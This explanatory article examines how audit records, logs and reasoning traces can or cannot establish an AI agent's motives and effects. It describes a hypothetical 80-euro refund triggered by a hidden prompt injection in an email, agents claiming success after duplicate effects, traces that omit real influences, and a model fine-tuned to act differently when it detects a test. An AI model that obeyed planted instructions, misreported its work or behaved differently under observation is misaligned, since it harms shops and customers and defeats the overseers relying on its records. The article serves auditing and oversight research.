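# What Evidence Can Establish About an AI Agent's Reasoning, Requests and Effects

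## What are an agent's reasoning, requests and effects?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, tools carry them out, and the model reads the results before choosing again. The model itself only produces text. Agents can answer customers, edit code and move money because other software turns part of that text into operations on real systems.

Someone who asks whether an agent behaved well may be asking about its reasoning, its requests or its effects. The agent's reasoning is why it acted. Its requests are the structured calls it makes to ask other systems to act, including arguments such as a recipient, an amount or a file name. Its effects are the changes outside the agent that follow from a request, such as a payment or a deleted file. Different parties hold the records of the three, and a complete record of one may contain nothing about the other two.

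### The parts of an agent

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes a working agent as a combination of a model, a harness, an environment, and a user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, passes its requests to tools, handles credentials, selects what the model reads, and usually writes the log. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a shop's order database or a bank. The review distinguishes the people an action affects from whoever delegated it, since someone can bear the consequences without having delegated or operated anything.

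This division matters for assigning blame as well as for engineering. Zhu and Cai point to coding agents whose performance changed when researchers redesigned the commands available to them without changing the model. Behavior that seems to come from the model may therefore come from the harness.

Many deployments require an agent's requests to pass through a gateway, a component outside the agent that can record or refuse them. The gateway limits the agent's authority, meaning what the agent can bring about with its credentials and connections.

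### One turn, step by step

A turn begins when the harness sends the model instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, all as text. The model then performs an internal computation, a series of numerical operations that produces new text one fragment (a "token") at a time. Only the party that runs the model can record these operations. For most commercial models, that is the company selling access, not the business that uses the agent.

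Before acting, the model may write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer or action. The business using the agent often cannot read this trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to the Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can obtain a summary written by a different model, but recent models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with a summary on request and a count of the reasoning tokens. Some steps have no trace because a model can skip writing one when it is only processing a tool's result, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

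Next the model emits a request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the request and passes it on, sometimes with additions. OpenAI's *Function calling*, which lists refunds for lost orders among its example tools, advises developers not to make the model fill in values their code already has. For a refund tool, the harness can supply the order number, so that the model provides no arguments. The request the model wrote then differs from the one the payment service received, and accurate logs of the two will not match.

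If there is a gateway, it checks each request and either allows or refuses it. It has access to the request and any context its builders provided, but not to the computation behind the request. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) bases its design on this separation. It treats the model's output as a proposal with a written justification, and separate control software tests the proposal against policy and the true state of the system before anything runs. Some tools, however, run outside the operator's control. Anthropic runs its web search and code execution tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the operator's software is notified.

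If the tool accepts the request, something may change. The party whose system changed is usually best placed to observe the change. For example, a payment company can check its ledger, and a customer can check a bank statement. The tool returns a result, the harness adds it to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Such results are the model's only information about the effect, so if one is wrong or never arrives, the model has to call another tool to find out what happened.

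### A refund of 80 euros

In a hypothetical case, a customer has paid an online shop 200 euros for an order that includes an 80-euro lamp. The shop's agent reads incoming email and can issue refunds. It outputs a request to refund 80 euros on this order and gives "requested by customer" as the reason. Stripe's *Create a refund* lists this as one of three values that the payment company accepts in that field.

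An agent might make this request because a customer reported that the lamp arrived broken and attached a photograph, or because someone planted an instruction in an email. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a defence against such attacks, defines a prompt injection as text in a data source, such as an email, file or web page, that addresses the agent and gives it instructions instead of being ordinary content of its kind. Suppose the lamp is fine, but the customer's email contains a hidden line telling the agent to refund 80 euros. (The attacker here has to be the customer, because Stripe returns money only to the original payment method.) The agent's request would be identical, character for character, to the one prompted by a valid complaint. The stated reason would also be accurate, in a sense, in both cases, since the customer did request the money.

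Where the money goes depends on what happens after the agent sends the request. No money moves if the gateway refuses the request or the connection fails before the payment service acts. A refund can also fail after the payment service has accepted the request. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a bank can send a refund back, for instance because the customer has closed the account, and that this can take up to 30 days.

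A timeout is enough to cause a double refund. The harness sends the request and receives no answer, although the payment service has issued the refund. The harness or the model then sends the request again. Stripe permits several partial refunds on one payment as long as they do not exceed the original total, so a payment of 200 can be refunded 80 twice. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, written for developers on its website platform, describes a safeguard in which the caller states how much the shop has already refunded and the server returns an error if the figure is wrong. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* recommends another safeguard, an idempotency key, which is a label that keeps a repeated request from acting twice. The shop in the example uses neither safeguard.

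In another variation, the agent reads the valid complaint and decides to refund the lamp, but leaves the amount out of its request. Stripe treats the amount as optional and refunds the whole payment when it is missing.

| What led to the request | Request | Nothing paid | Paid once | Paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid complaint | Refund 80 euros | Customer still lacks the 80 euros due | Customer receives the 80 euros due | Customer receives 160; shop loses 80 |
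| Planted instruction | Refund 80 euros | Nobody loses money | Shop loses 80 | Shop loses 160 |
| Valid complaint | Refund, no amount given | Customer still lacks the 80 euros due | Customer receives 200; shop loses 120 | Cannot happen: the service rejects a second full refund |

### Why one level does not determine another

In both rows that start from a valid complaint, the agent has read the same email and may have written the same trace, ending with the conclusion that the customer should get the price of the lamp back. Yet one request is for 80 euros and the other, by omission, for 200, so the same reasoning can lead to different requests. In their formal model, He and Yu assume that for a single goal and a single description of the system's state, the language model gives at least two different proposals a probability above zero. This assumption fits the way language models usually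 work, by drawing each fragment of text at random from a range of likely ones. Without that randomness, the reasoning would still not fully determine the request, because the harness can fill in or alter arguments after the model has finished.

The two requests for exactly 80 euros show that a request does not reveal the reasoning behind it. An investigator with a perfect copy of the request could not tell whether a broken lamp or a hidden line of text prompted it. The email would help a good deal, but it would establish only what the agent was given. If the email contained both a true complaint and a planted instruction, its full text would not show which one the agent acted on.

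In each row, neither the reasoning nor the request determines the effect. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) formalizes this gap. Req(*a*) is the set of protected effects that an action *a* requests, as verified by a monitor outside the agent. Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects that occur when the action runs in state *S*, which includes the model, the harness, the tools and the phase of the task. Only Eff depends on the state, because a changed tool or harness may do more than the call indicates. The paper's security proof requires Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*), meaning that every effect that occurs must be among those requested. The paper makes whoever builds the monitor responsible for meeting this condition, and a change that the monitor fails to observe can break it.

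For example, according to Stripe, a refund request that gives "fraudulent" as the reason also adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. Someone who thought the reason field was only a comment would miss this effect.

Timeouts widen the gap further because the agent itself may not know which column of the table applies. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests how models respond when a tool call times out and a later lookup finds no sign of the action. The original request may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have succeeded without yet showing up in the lookup. If it failed, resending it without a valid key produces one effect, and doing nothing produces none. In the other two cases, resending it without a valid key produces two effects, and doing nothing produces one.

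An agent's closing report is weak evidence of its effects. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 episodes in a simulated set of services and injected faults such as lost answers and late execution. Where an effect had happened twice, the agent still claimed success 90% of the time. *Verify by Doing* (2026) includes a rule for evaluators that a successful return does not prove that every requested consequence occurred, and that being unable to see the end state does not prove failure.

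### Trace and computation, explanation and evidence

A language model's "reasoning" can mean the internal computation that produces a request or the written trace, which is another output of that computation. The model reads its own trace as it continues, so the trace can influence a request without being a full or accurate account of how the request came about. If the planted line in the refund example also told the agent what reason to write down, the trace might mention a broken lamp in both cases.

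*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a standard record in which agents note their reasons as they work. It acknowledges that the record contains the agent's report about its reasoning, which may differ from its internal computation. The agent may write a coherent story that does not match its actual decision process, or fill the fields with plausible but empty remarks. The paper still defends self-reports, comparing them to doctors' case notes and written legal opinions and arguing that nobody can study how faithful the reports are until systems record them. This is a good argument for keeping the records, but it does not make any single entry more reliable.

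Evidence for an explanation, or account of why something happened, is anything we would expect to look different if the explanation were false. The reason field on the refund fails this test because it would read the same whether or not the lamp was broken. A photograph that reached the mail server before the agent ran is decent evidence that the lamp was broken, but much poorer evidence that the agent issued the refund because of the photograph. The agent would have received the same file if a hidden instruction had caused it to issue the refund.

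Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that in security work a model's fluent assertion that a patch fixes a flaw can easily take the place of a test. *Agent-Sentry* warns its reviewing model about a related pattern, in which an agent follows an instruction it read somewhere and then says the value it used came from the user. Explanations are still useful as leads. If the trace mentions a photograph, for example, an investigator knows to look for one.

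### Who asks which question

A developer who has to repair the agent needs to know why it issued the refund. If a planted line caused it, the agent needs protection against hostile text. If the cause was an omitted amount, the tool needs a better description. The operator, here the shop, needs to know whether the agent was allowed to refund 80 euros on this order. The person who ended up with too little money is concerned with the harm, and may care very little how the model came to cause it.

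An answer to one of these questions can mislead when applied to another. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines safeguards that try to detect attacks by measuring how strongly outside content influenced a tool call. Users authorise actions without supplying every detail. If a shop owner tells an agent to refund broken items, the agent must get the price from the order database, so even a legitimate refund depends on outside content. In matched comparisons, moving a required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool's result changed the influence score more, on average, than making the action unauthorised did. A threshold that flagged no harmless calls in the tests missed most of the matched unauthorised ones. The score carried some information about threats, but what influenced a call was a poor guide to whether anyone had permitted it.

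A correct permission decision can also harm the user. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's own agent then demands the applicant's complete bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor correctly stops the process. The applicant loses the deposit and has no flat. Security engineers would record a success because they measure the monitor's decision rather than its result for the applicant.

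Bhatia and Neuman also distinguish two questions about permission, whether an action follows the rules and whether the user wanted it. Software can check beforehand whether an action would follow rules such as a spending limit, and can confirm afterwards that it did. Nobody can confirm in the same way that the user wanted the action, because the user's intention can't be observed directly and later feedback depends on how things turned out. Zhang and Zhang accept the same limit on their own theorem, which bounds an agent's effects but doesn't establish whether an action served the user's intent.

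*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) classes claims as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The records of a single refund might support the claim that the agent stayed within its limit and contradict the claim that the customer received 80 euros. The claim that a planted instruction played no part might be undecidable from the same records.

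## When does a record settle a claim about an agent?

Companies publish many claims about their AI systems that outsiders cannot check. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of test protocols and lack of access to the evaluation conditions. Better logs would not solve the problem of ambiguous wording, because an auditor would still not know exactly what to look for.

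*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* starts with the claim and then turns to the records. Its running example is a firm whose agent summarizes and emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

### Fixing the claim before reading the records

The paper calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies no policy, actions, period, records or rule.

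The firm's statement fails too, so the paper rewrites it to rely on grants. A grant is a recorded permission for a stated kind of request, issued by a system the agent does not control, in this case an authorization server.

| Element | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
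| Scope | The agent's external emails with attachments, for the whole of March 2026 |
| Records and who writes them | The agent's own log; the authorization server's log of grants; the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | One email shown to violate P-7 contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that the records cover every such email and that each one complied |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents at once. An auditor could therefore find the rewritten claim supported even if the firm's original claim was false, for instance if the agent had sent an unapproved email with no attachment. Anyone relying on the verdict needs to read the rewritten version.

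The order of work matters because parties who have already seen the records could choose a rule to fit them. If the firm knew that some emails carried only a click in a chat window, it would have a reason to argue that a click counts as approval. The paper takes this order from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Under that standard, practitioners ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence.

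### Three verdicts

The paper defines three verdicts for a claim that every action in a given period met a policy. The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that at least one covered action violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every covered action and each action complied. Otherwise, it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

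An earlier framework, in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), applied similar verdicts to single actions. The paper proves that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contain, nobody can tell from that log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. For example, if a rule requires a user's approval before the agent calls a certain tool, a log with a million tool calls but no approval field cannot show whether the agent followed the rule.

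In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) treated each basic fact about a hospital's disclosures as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a privacy policy as the log allows, then returns a shorter policy containing only the conditions that remain open, which shows what to find out next. As more records arrive, an unknown fact can become true or false, but a settled fact stays settled. They estimated that software could check every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses on sending health information in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

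### Records that fit two histories

The central argument of *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* is a lemma about when records cannot settle a claim. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The lemma is that if a sound rule is given the same records in two worlds, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

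Suppose two worlds produce identical records, but the claim is true in only one of them. A rule based only on the record must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

In the refund example, suppose the shop claims that every refund its agent issued in March had a valid grant. The agent's log lists two refunds, both with grants. These may have been the only refunds, or the agent may have issued a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log would be the same in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell whether the claim is true, even with more careful reading or better software.

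The hard part of applying the lemma is finding the second history, in which the claim is false but the records are the same. An auditor who suspects that the evidence is too thin must describe such a history specifically. If none is possible, the lemma does not apply.

Soundness is also a very strict standard, because a sound rule must never be wrong. The verdict is "undecidable" even if the second history is far-fetched, so the word does not mean that the evidence is evenly balanced. The paper leaves aside sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), which auditors use to reach conclusions without certainty.

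The proofs that follow also need assumptions about who can falsify records and how. In the paper's model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. The audited party may leave actions out of its records, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records.

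### Why contradiction is easier than support

A single email that violated P-7 disproves the claim that every email complied with it. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, then that email violated P-7 in every history that fits the records. This is true even if other logs are missing.

No number of good emails is enough to support the claim, because it also covers emails that nobody has looked at. The paper derives three conditions from this and proves that, in its model, support is impossible if any one of them is missing.

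The first condition is coverage, which means that any additional violation would have changed at least one independent record. Without coverage, the agent could have committed one more violation and omitted it from its own log. The records would then be the same whether the claim was true or false, so by the lemma they can't support it. Coverage usually requires a second record in which every relevant action must appear, which the auditor compares with the agent's log. Entries found only in the second record suggest omissions from the log, and entries found only in the log may describe actions that never took place.

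*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) defines coverage as C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number of those with a valid record that someone has found. N has to come from outside the log, for example from a workflow specification. If the auditor takes it from the log itself, missing events drop out of both numbers and coverage looks perfect. Even C = 1 doesn't rule out missing records of events that nobody expected.

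The second condition is that authorization must apply to the action's actual arguments. If a policy requires a person to approve each email with its recipient and attachment, an independent record has to show that a person approved that recipient and that attachment. Otherwise, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved them. Agents often record their own approvals, but those records are not independent because the agent is the party being audited. AIMS, a draft internet standard for agent identity that the paper examines, requires audit logs to include the action requested but does not require them to include arguments such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still leave P-7 undecidable.

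Third, the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. If another party holds a recent fingerprint, the operator also cannot rebuild the whole chain undetected. These techniques protect only entries that exist. If the agent never logs an action, the fingerprints and signatures still verify. In one experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a hash chain verified on all 28 runs in which the harness had written a false record.

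A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges that its recorder misses any action that bypasses its gateway, and that its log alone cannot reveal an event dropped from within a batch. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering the entries on each channel so that an omission leaves a visible gap, but this works only on channels its monitors cover.

A record that meets all three conditions may still not support the claim. For example, the gateway must also be impossible to bypass, and no entry in its log can prove that it is.

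### Records made before, during and after a run

When a record is made also limits what it can settle. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 72 auditing methods on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. Before a run, only the plan and configuration exist, and an auditor can ask whether the agent has more permissions than its task needs. During the run, the auditor can ask whether the steps so far point to failure. Afterward, the auditor can ask whether the run failed, at which step and why.

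Auditors make errors when they substitute an agent's configuration, which shows what it could do, for a run record, which shows what it did, or the reverse. For some configurations, the benchmark labelled a permission excessive if the agent had not used it in one observed run. Zhao and colleagues note that this is only a proxy, since an agent may need a permission it did not use in that run.

A finished record does not guarantee an answer either. On 126 failed runs, the best method identified the failing step 45% of the time. That score alone does not show whether the records contained too little information or the method was weak. The lemma can identify some cases where the record contains too little information. If the same record fits two histories with different failing steps, no method can determine the failing step from that record alone.

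### One claim, five sets of records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through the March claim with five sets of evidence, labelled A to E. Its authors created the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

In State A the auditor has only the configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the agent's task involves a single outside lawyer. From this the auditor can establish what the agent was able to do, but not whether the March claim is true, because a configuration contains no record of any email.

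State B adds three systems' records of one email. The agent's log names a grant. The authorization server's log shows that a user approved that grant, for the same recipient and attachment, four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery. The gateway also computed the attachment's fingerprint, which matches that of the approved attachment. This email therefore complied with P-7, but settling the March claim still requires matching records for every other delivery.

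In State C the agent has emailed an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under a user's account, and names no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. These records contradict the March claim. The user may well have wanted the email sent, but P-7 requires a grant, and the firm cannot now count the confirmation as one because the rule was in place before anyone read the records.

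The agent's log also shows no grant for the email in State D, but here the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. If grants stay valid for weeks, a one-hour gap could prevent an auditor from proving that any later email in those weeks lacked a grant.

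In State E, a signed, hash-chained agent log passes every integrity check and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the agent's log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant for the fourth email, so it would be a violation if the agent sent it. The records do not establish who sent it, so the verdict stays undecidable until another record does. The paper suggests that the gateway should log which software client sent each email.

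### A claim about motive

The paper states that even a full set of records cannot establish the user's intent. It does not apply its lemma to the agent's own reasons, but extending it to them is a small step because the proof works for any claim that is true in one history and false in another.

A request log alone cannot settle the claim that no planted instruction caused a refund in March. Either a broken lamp or a hidden line in an email could have led to the 80-euro refund, and both histories leave the same log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so a sound rule that uses only the request log must return "undecidable". Signing the log or having an honest gateway write it would not change this, because the log is accurate and complete in both histories.

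The result holds only if both histories fit the records, and further records can sometimes rule one out. If an independent and complete archive of everything the agent read contains no planted instruction, the second history is impossible and the claim is supported. This method can settle some claims about motive without access to the agent's reasoning, but it fails when the archive contains both a true complaint and a hidden instruction. The auditor would then need evidence that differs between the two histories. The agent's reasoning trace might differ, but the paper's model offers no assurance about it, because the model assumes that the audited party never invents actions without assuming the same about reasons.

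More observations of the same kind may not settle a claim about an agent. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers an agent that undergoes a finite set of tests and can detect some signal that it is being tested. If two hypotheses about what governs the agent's behavior, θ and θ′, assign the same probability to every possible dataset *D* of test results, so that *P*θ(*D*) = *P*θ′(*D*), then no procedure that uses only test results can tell them apart, however often the tests are repeated. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behavior, has a related difficulty because several goals often fit the behavior equally well.

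The theorem assumes two hypotheses that agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere, and its conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. Its practical importance depends on whether such pairs occur among real models. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same purpose was only implicit. This shows that someone can build such a model, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

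The same paper also limits how much an agent's behavior can differ between testing and real use. Let *I* be the information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested or in real use. The probability of any set of actions can then differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*). An agent that can barely tell the settings apart must therefore behave almost the same in both, whatever its reasons.

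Garg and colleagues faced this problem with people's beliefs. HIPAA lets a hospital give police a patient's information if it believes the patient's death was suspicious. Their algorithm leaves such beliefs for a person to resolve and checks the rest of the clause.

An operator can similarly make a claim that does not depend on motive, such as "Every refund fell within a grant that a person approved." This claim has the same truth value in both refund histories, and logs of grants and refunds could settle it. It is a weaker assurance, because a person may have approved the refund based on the same false complaint.

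### What the method assumes

The proofs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* depend on a second writer that is accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the server's log and its IT department exports the gateway's. Both are independent of the agent's team, but they are still part of the firm. This could satisfy a manager checking on a colleague's project, but a customer who suspects the firm as a whole would have less reason to accept it.

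The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is also open to question, since the false records in Dai and colleagues' experiment included invented sentences as well as omissions. This assumption matters most for contradiction, because in State C the agent's own log entry is part of the proof that the agent sent the email.

Nobody has tested whether the method works in practice. The paper describes a possible test, in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete fields or whole logs, and measure how often auditors reached the right verdict and how long they took. The method also does not cover responsibility across chains of agents that delegate to one another, or policies that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information.

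### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates logging for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on a system's use or on the product it belongs to. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation in use.

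Among high-risk systems, the article sets minimum log contents only for those used for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 12 supplies part of one of the four elements of an auditable claim. It requires records, but it does not specify a writer, a second record for comparison, a policy or a decision rule. Its text allows an agent's own harness to be the only writer. The firm in the email case could have such a log and still be unable to support its claim about March.

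The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

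Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft European logging standard, EN 18229-1, covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to record, and which events deployers should monitor. In late September 2026 the draft was still awaiting approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that guidance also ask deployers to name a second writer for every class of consequential action in each deployment, and to compare the two records routinely.

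## What does a written reasoning trace show about why an agent acted?

A request log cannot show whether a broken lamp or a planted instruction led to the 80-euro refund, so an investigator may turn to the agent's reasoning trace. Suppose the trace contains the sentence "The photo shows a broken lamp, so I should refund its price." The investigator might use it to support any of three claims, each of which needs a different test: that the model wrote those words, that such words predict what the agent does, or that the photo caused the refund.

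| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model wrote these words | Compare them with the raw output kept by whoever ran the model |
| Such words predict what the agent does | Have someone judge new cases from the traces, then compare the judgments with what happened |
| The words describe what caused the action | Change the suspected cause, or the trace itself, and see whether the action changes |

Research on these tests often uses two terms, monitorability and faithfulness. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what an agent is doing or will do. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions and outputs as part of that evidence, but most of the studies below concern the trace. Faithfulness is how closely a trace reflects the computation that produced the action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought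 Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one property does not establish the other.

### Whose words are they?

A trace may not even contain the model's own words, since a developer may have only a summary written by another model. Li and colleagues point out that such a summary can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction in the raw trace, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A harness can also write a false log, as it did in the *Hearsay* experiment. The raw output held by the company that ran the model is the best evidence of what the model wrote.

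The agent's visible reply is a poor substitute for its trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers added misleading hints to 498 exam questions. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The trace and the visible answer diverged in 55% of these cases, ranging from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

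### Adding a cue and looking for it in the trace

Researchers usually test whether a trace is faithful by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the trace reports its influence. They run a model many times on the question alone, then repeat the runs with a cue such as "I think the answer is A". If the model now chooses A more often, the cue must have influenced some of the answers. The researchers then count how many of the traces that ended in A present the cue as a reason. If there are too few to account for the increase, some traces are leaving out a cause.

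Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) ran early versions of this test and found that cues could change a model's answer without any acknowledgment in the trace. The models they tested are now old, and later researchers have made the test stricter.

Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment is difficult. *Lie to Me* (2026) had three language models judge whether each trace depended on the hint. Traces that mentioned the hint only to dismiss it, question it or check it independently did not count as acknowledgments. The judges read only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so they would have missed any later reliance on the hint.

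A more serious objection, from Emmons and colleagues (2025), is that the early failures came from tasks the model could do without writing anything, so it used the trace only to rationalize an answer it already had. They expected the trace to be monitorable on tasks that require written reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on hard problems. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 traces per case with and without it. They then looked at cases where the model reached the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time if it had to answer immediately. In these cases the model needed the trace, so it could not have been rationalizing an answer it already had.

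For the small open model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a field about thyroxine medication influenced at least 24%, but these factors almost never appeared as reasons in the traces.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only at the last moment, after working through the laboratory values in writing. They let the model reason without the fact and inserted it once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so both facts had acted mostly through the reasoning process, without appearing in it as reasons.

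Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the observer is looking for. If so, the refund investigator has reason to doubt the trace, because obeying a one-line instruction in an email probably takes very few steps. But the experiments were limited to harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

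The test's results also apply to a collection of traces, not to any one of them. If a cue raises the rate of some answer from 30% to 50%, nobody can tell from those rates which answers it caused. Similar tests on the shop's agent could show that its traces often omit planted instructions, but not whether the trace of this refund omitted one.

A trace that cites the planted line as the agent's reason is more informative than one that doesn't mention it. Models often omit real influences, so an omission does little to rule out that the line had an effect. A model would be less likely to cite a line it had ignored. This difference holds only for models that don't cite everything. Bürger and colleagues note that a model that listed every fact in its prompt as influential would get a perfect score on their test.

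### Changing the trace itself

Researchers can also look for causes by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, paraphrased them, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with filler.

A newer version restarts the model from successive points in its own trace. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) sampled dozens of continuations from each point. They called a passage consequential if adding it changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only 15% of traces from the open model GPT-OSS-20B contained a consequential passage on a set of ethical judgments, and 42% of traces from the larger GPT-OSS-120B did on graduate-level science questions.

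In the other traces, the model may have settled on its answer before writing anything, or many steps may each have had an effect too small to meet the threshold. A consequential passage shows that the written words affected the answer, but the trace may leave out other influences. For example, a passage about laboratory values could change the diagnosis while the patient's sex affected how the model wrote that passage.

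### Testing what a monitor can detect

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), asked what a monitor can find out from a trace, whether or not the trace is complete. A monitor here is usually another language model that reads the agent's output. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe the study's three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change the input or environment, and the monitor looks for evidence that the change influenced the model's behavior.
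- Process tests use correct answers, and the monitor looks for evidence of a valid route to the solution, such as the use of a particular theorem.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to detect something that researchers have labeled independently from the model's actions, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only the trace, only the actions, or everything. A monitor's success is weak evidence about the trace if the monitor could have succeeded from the actions alone. In earlier work on coding agents, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors caught cheating more effectively with the trace than with only actions and outputs. Anwar and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that access to traces often improves monitoring substantially.

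Reading the trace does not always give a monitor an advantage. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, on a small balanced set of cases, a monitor correctly separated answers that a hint had changed from answers that the hint had not changed. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that the trace had helped.

The score for an intervention test must allow for behavior that would have happened anyway. Let *p*₁ be the rate of the behavior with the intervention and *p*₀ the rate without it. Of the cases where the behavior occurs with the intervention, at least a fraction *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ must be due to it. If the monitor reports the intervention's influence in a fraction *d* of all the cases where the behavior occurs with the intervention, its sensitivity score is *d* / *R*, capped at 1.

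Suppose researchers run the refund agent 1,000 times on an email with a planted line and 1,000 times on the same email without it. The agent issues 500 refunds with the line and 300 without, so *R* = 0.4, and at least 200 of the 500 refunds would not have been issued without the line. If the monitor reports the line's influence in 100 of the 500, a fraction of 0.2, its score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

Guan and colleagues' full score multiplies this sensitivity by the geometric mean of two specificities, each the share of cases that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged. One covers runs in which the intervention was present but the behavior did not occur, and the other covers runs without the intervention. Without the specificities, a monitor could score perfectly by flagging everything.

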